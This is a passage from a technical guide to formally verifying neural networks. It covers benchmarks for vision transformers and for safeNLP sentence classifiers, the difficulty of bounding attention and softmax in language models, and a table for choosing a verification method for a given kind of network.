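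Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are at the other extreme. The two in the competition have only two and three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 balls safe. The benchmark excludes queries that a simple linear bound could prove, which makes the task look harder than it is for an average image. It also excludes queries for which PGD found an adversarial input.

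One tool, ACT, reported all 200 balls safe. If correct, that would be a large advance, but this benchmark can't confirm it because the known adversarial inputs have been removed. A false claim of safety would probably go unnoticed, as Marabou's did in 2023.

### Language models

Formal search has so far reached language models mainly through small networks attached to them. The sentence classifiers in the table above come from the safeNLP benchmark, which covers two uses of chatbots. In one, the classifier has to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The other concerns medical questions. Ladner and colleagues describe how each query arises:

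1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognize, and generate variants with the same meaning. Some change characters or words, and a language model called Vicuna rephrases whole sentences.
2. Convert the sentence and its variants into vectors with Sentence-BERT, a language model made for this purpose. In the benchmark each vector has 30 coordinates.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
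4. Ask whether the classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

With 20 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 1,080 queries. The proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT itself, which may place a new paraphrase outside the box. Each of the 662 counterexamples is a point in the box, but there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would convert into that point, so 662 is not a count of sentences that fool the classifier.

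None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that writes text, but in 2026 NeuralSAT's developers published *ZonoGPT*, which works towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that can enclose all the values a network might compute.

Attention is one obstacle to finishing the search because its scores are computed by multiplying numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from another, and both factors are uncertain when the input can vary. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, the true minimum of z·z is 0. Interval arithmetic gives −1 because it treats the two factors as independent, and the standard linear relaxation of a product also gives −1. Splitting at z = 0 corrects the minimum, but the linear bounds still leave a gap elsewhere because z² is curved on every interval. A ReLU, by contrast, is exactly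 linear on each side of a single split.

The layer then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which involves exponentials and a division, and multiplies the weights by further uncertain values. The number of scores also grows with the square of the text's length, so 1,000 tokens give a million scores in each attention head. Language models normally also use layer normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input. The vision transformer benchmark replaces it with batch normalization, which is linear after training.

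Text also has no natural equivalent of a small ball, since one cannot change a word by 1/255. This can be an advantage for very small changes, because every possible input can be tested. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, replacing any one token in a 20-token sentence gives about a million inputs, and running the model on all of them is a complete proof without a verifier. Replacing any two gives almost 5 × 10^11 inputs, which is too many to run.

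Even if changes are restricted to synonyms, ten synonyms for each of the 20 words allow 11^20 sentences, or about 7 × 10^20. A verifier can cover them all at once by putting a box around the vectors for each word and its synonyms. But most points in such a box correspond to no word, so the bounds are looser than they need to be.

The hardest obstacle may be deciding what to prove, because adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier work on verifying language systems used different data, perturbations and training methods, which made the results hard to compare, and there was no common benchmark. A chatbot's output is also hard to specify. A margin between two classes can show that the first token of a reply stays the same, but each later token depends on the ones before it, and "harmless" is not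 a class that the model scores.

### Choosing a method

The network usually narrows the choice considerably:

| Network | Sensible method | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, such as a controller | complete verifier that can split inputs | an answer to nearly every query |
| Image classifier with certified training | short attack, then branch and bound | few undecided queries, more on wide networks |
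| Image classifier with ordinary or PGD training | strong attack, with a verifier for small ε | many undecided queries as ε grows |
| Network too large for a verifier | randomized smoothing | a probabilistic radius for the averaged classifier |
| Language model | attacks, plus exhaustive checks of very small changes | test results, with proofs only for narrow questions |

Before a large verification run, it helps to compute fast bounds for about a hundred inputs and count the unstable ReLUs. If the count is in the hundreds and the bounds rule out few classes, most of the queries may time out. One can then reduce ε or retrain the network before running the verifier for weeks.

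Someone who still controls the training should fix ε first, because the best settings depend on it. Kaulen and colleagues found that at small radii, SABR worked better for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for certifying the most images. At 8/255, plain IBP is a reasonable start if standard accuracy matters more. For any method, they should choose the settings on images outside the test set.

The purpose also determines how long to let the verifier run. About 100 seconds per image is enough to rank training methods on CIFAR-10. For an aircraft controller with a few dozen safety properties, each unanswered query leaves safety unproved in a specific situation, so a search of several days may be justified. For a language product, it is more realistic to verify a small classifier that screens inputs before they reach the model, as safeNLP proposes.
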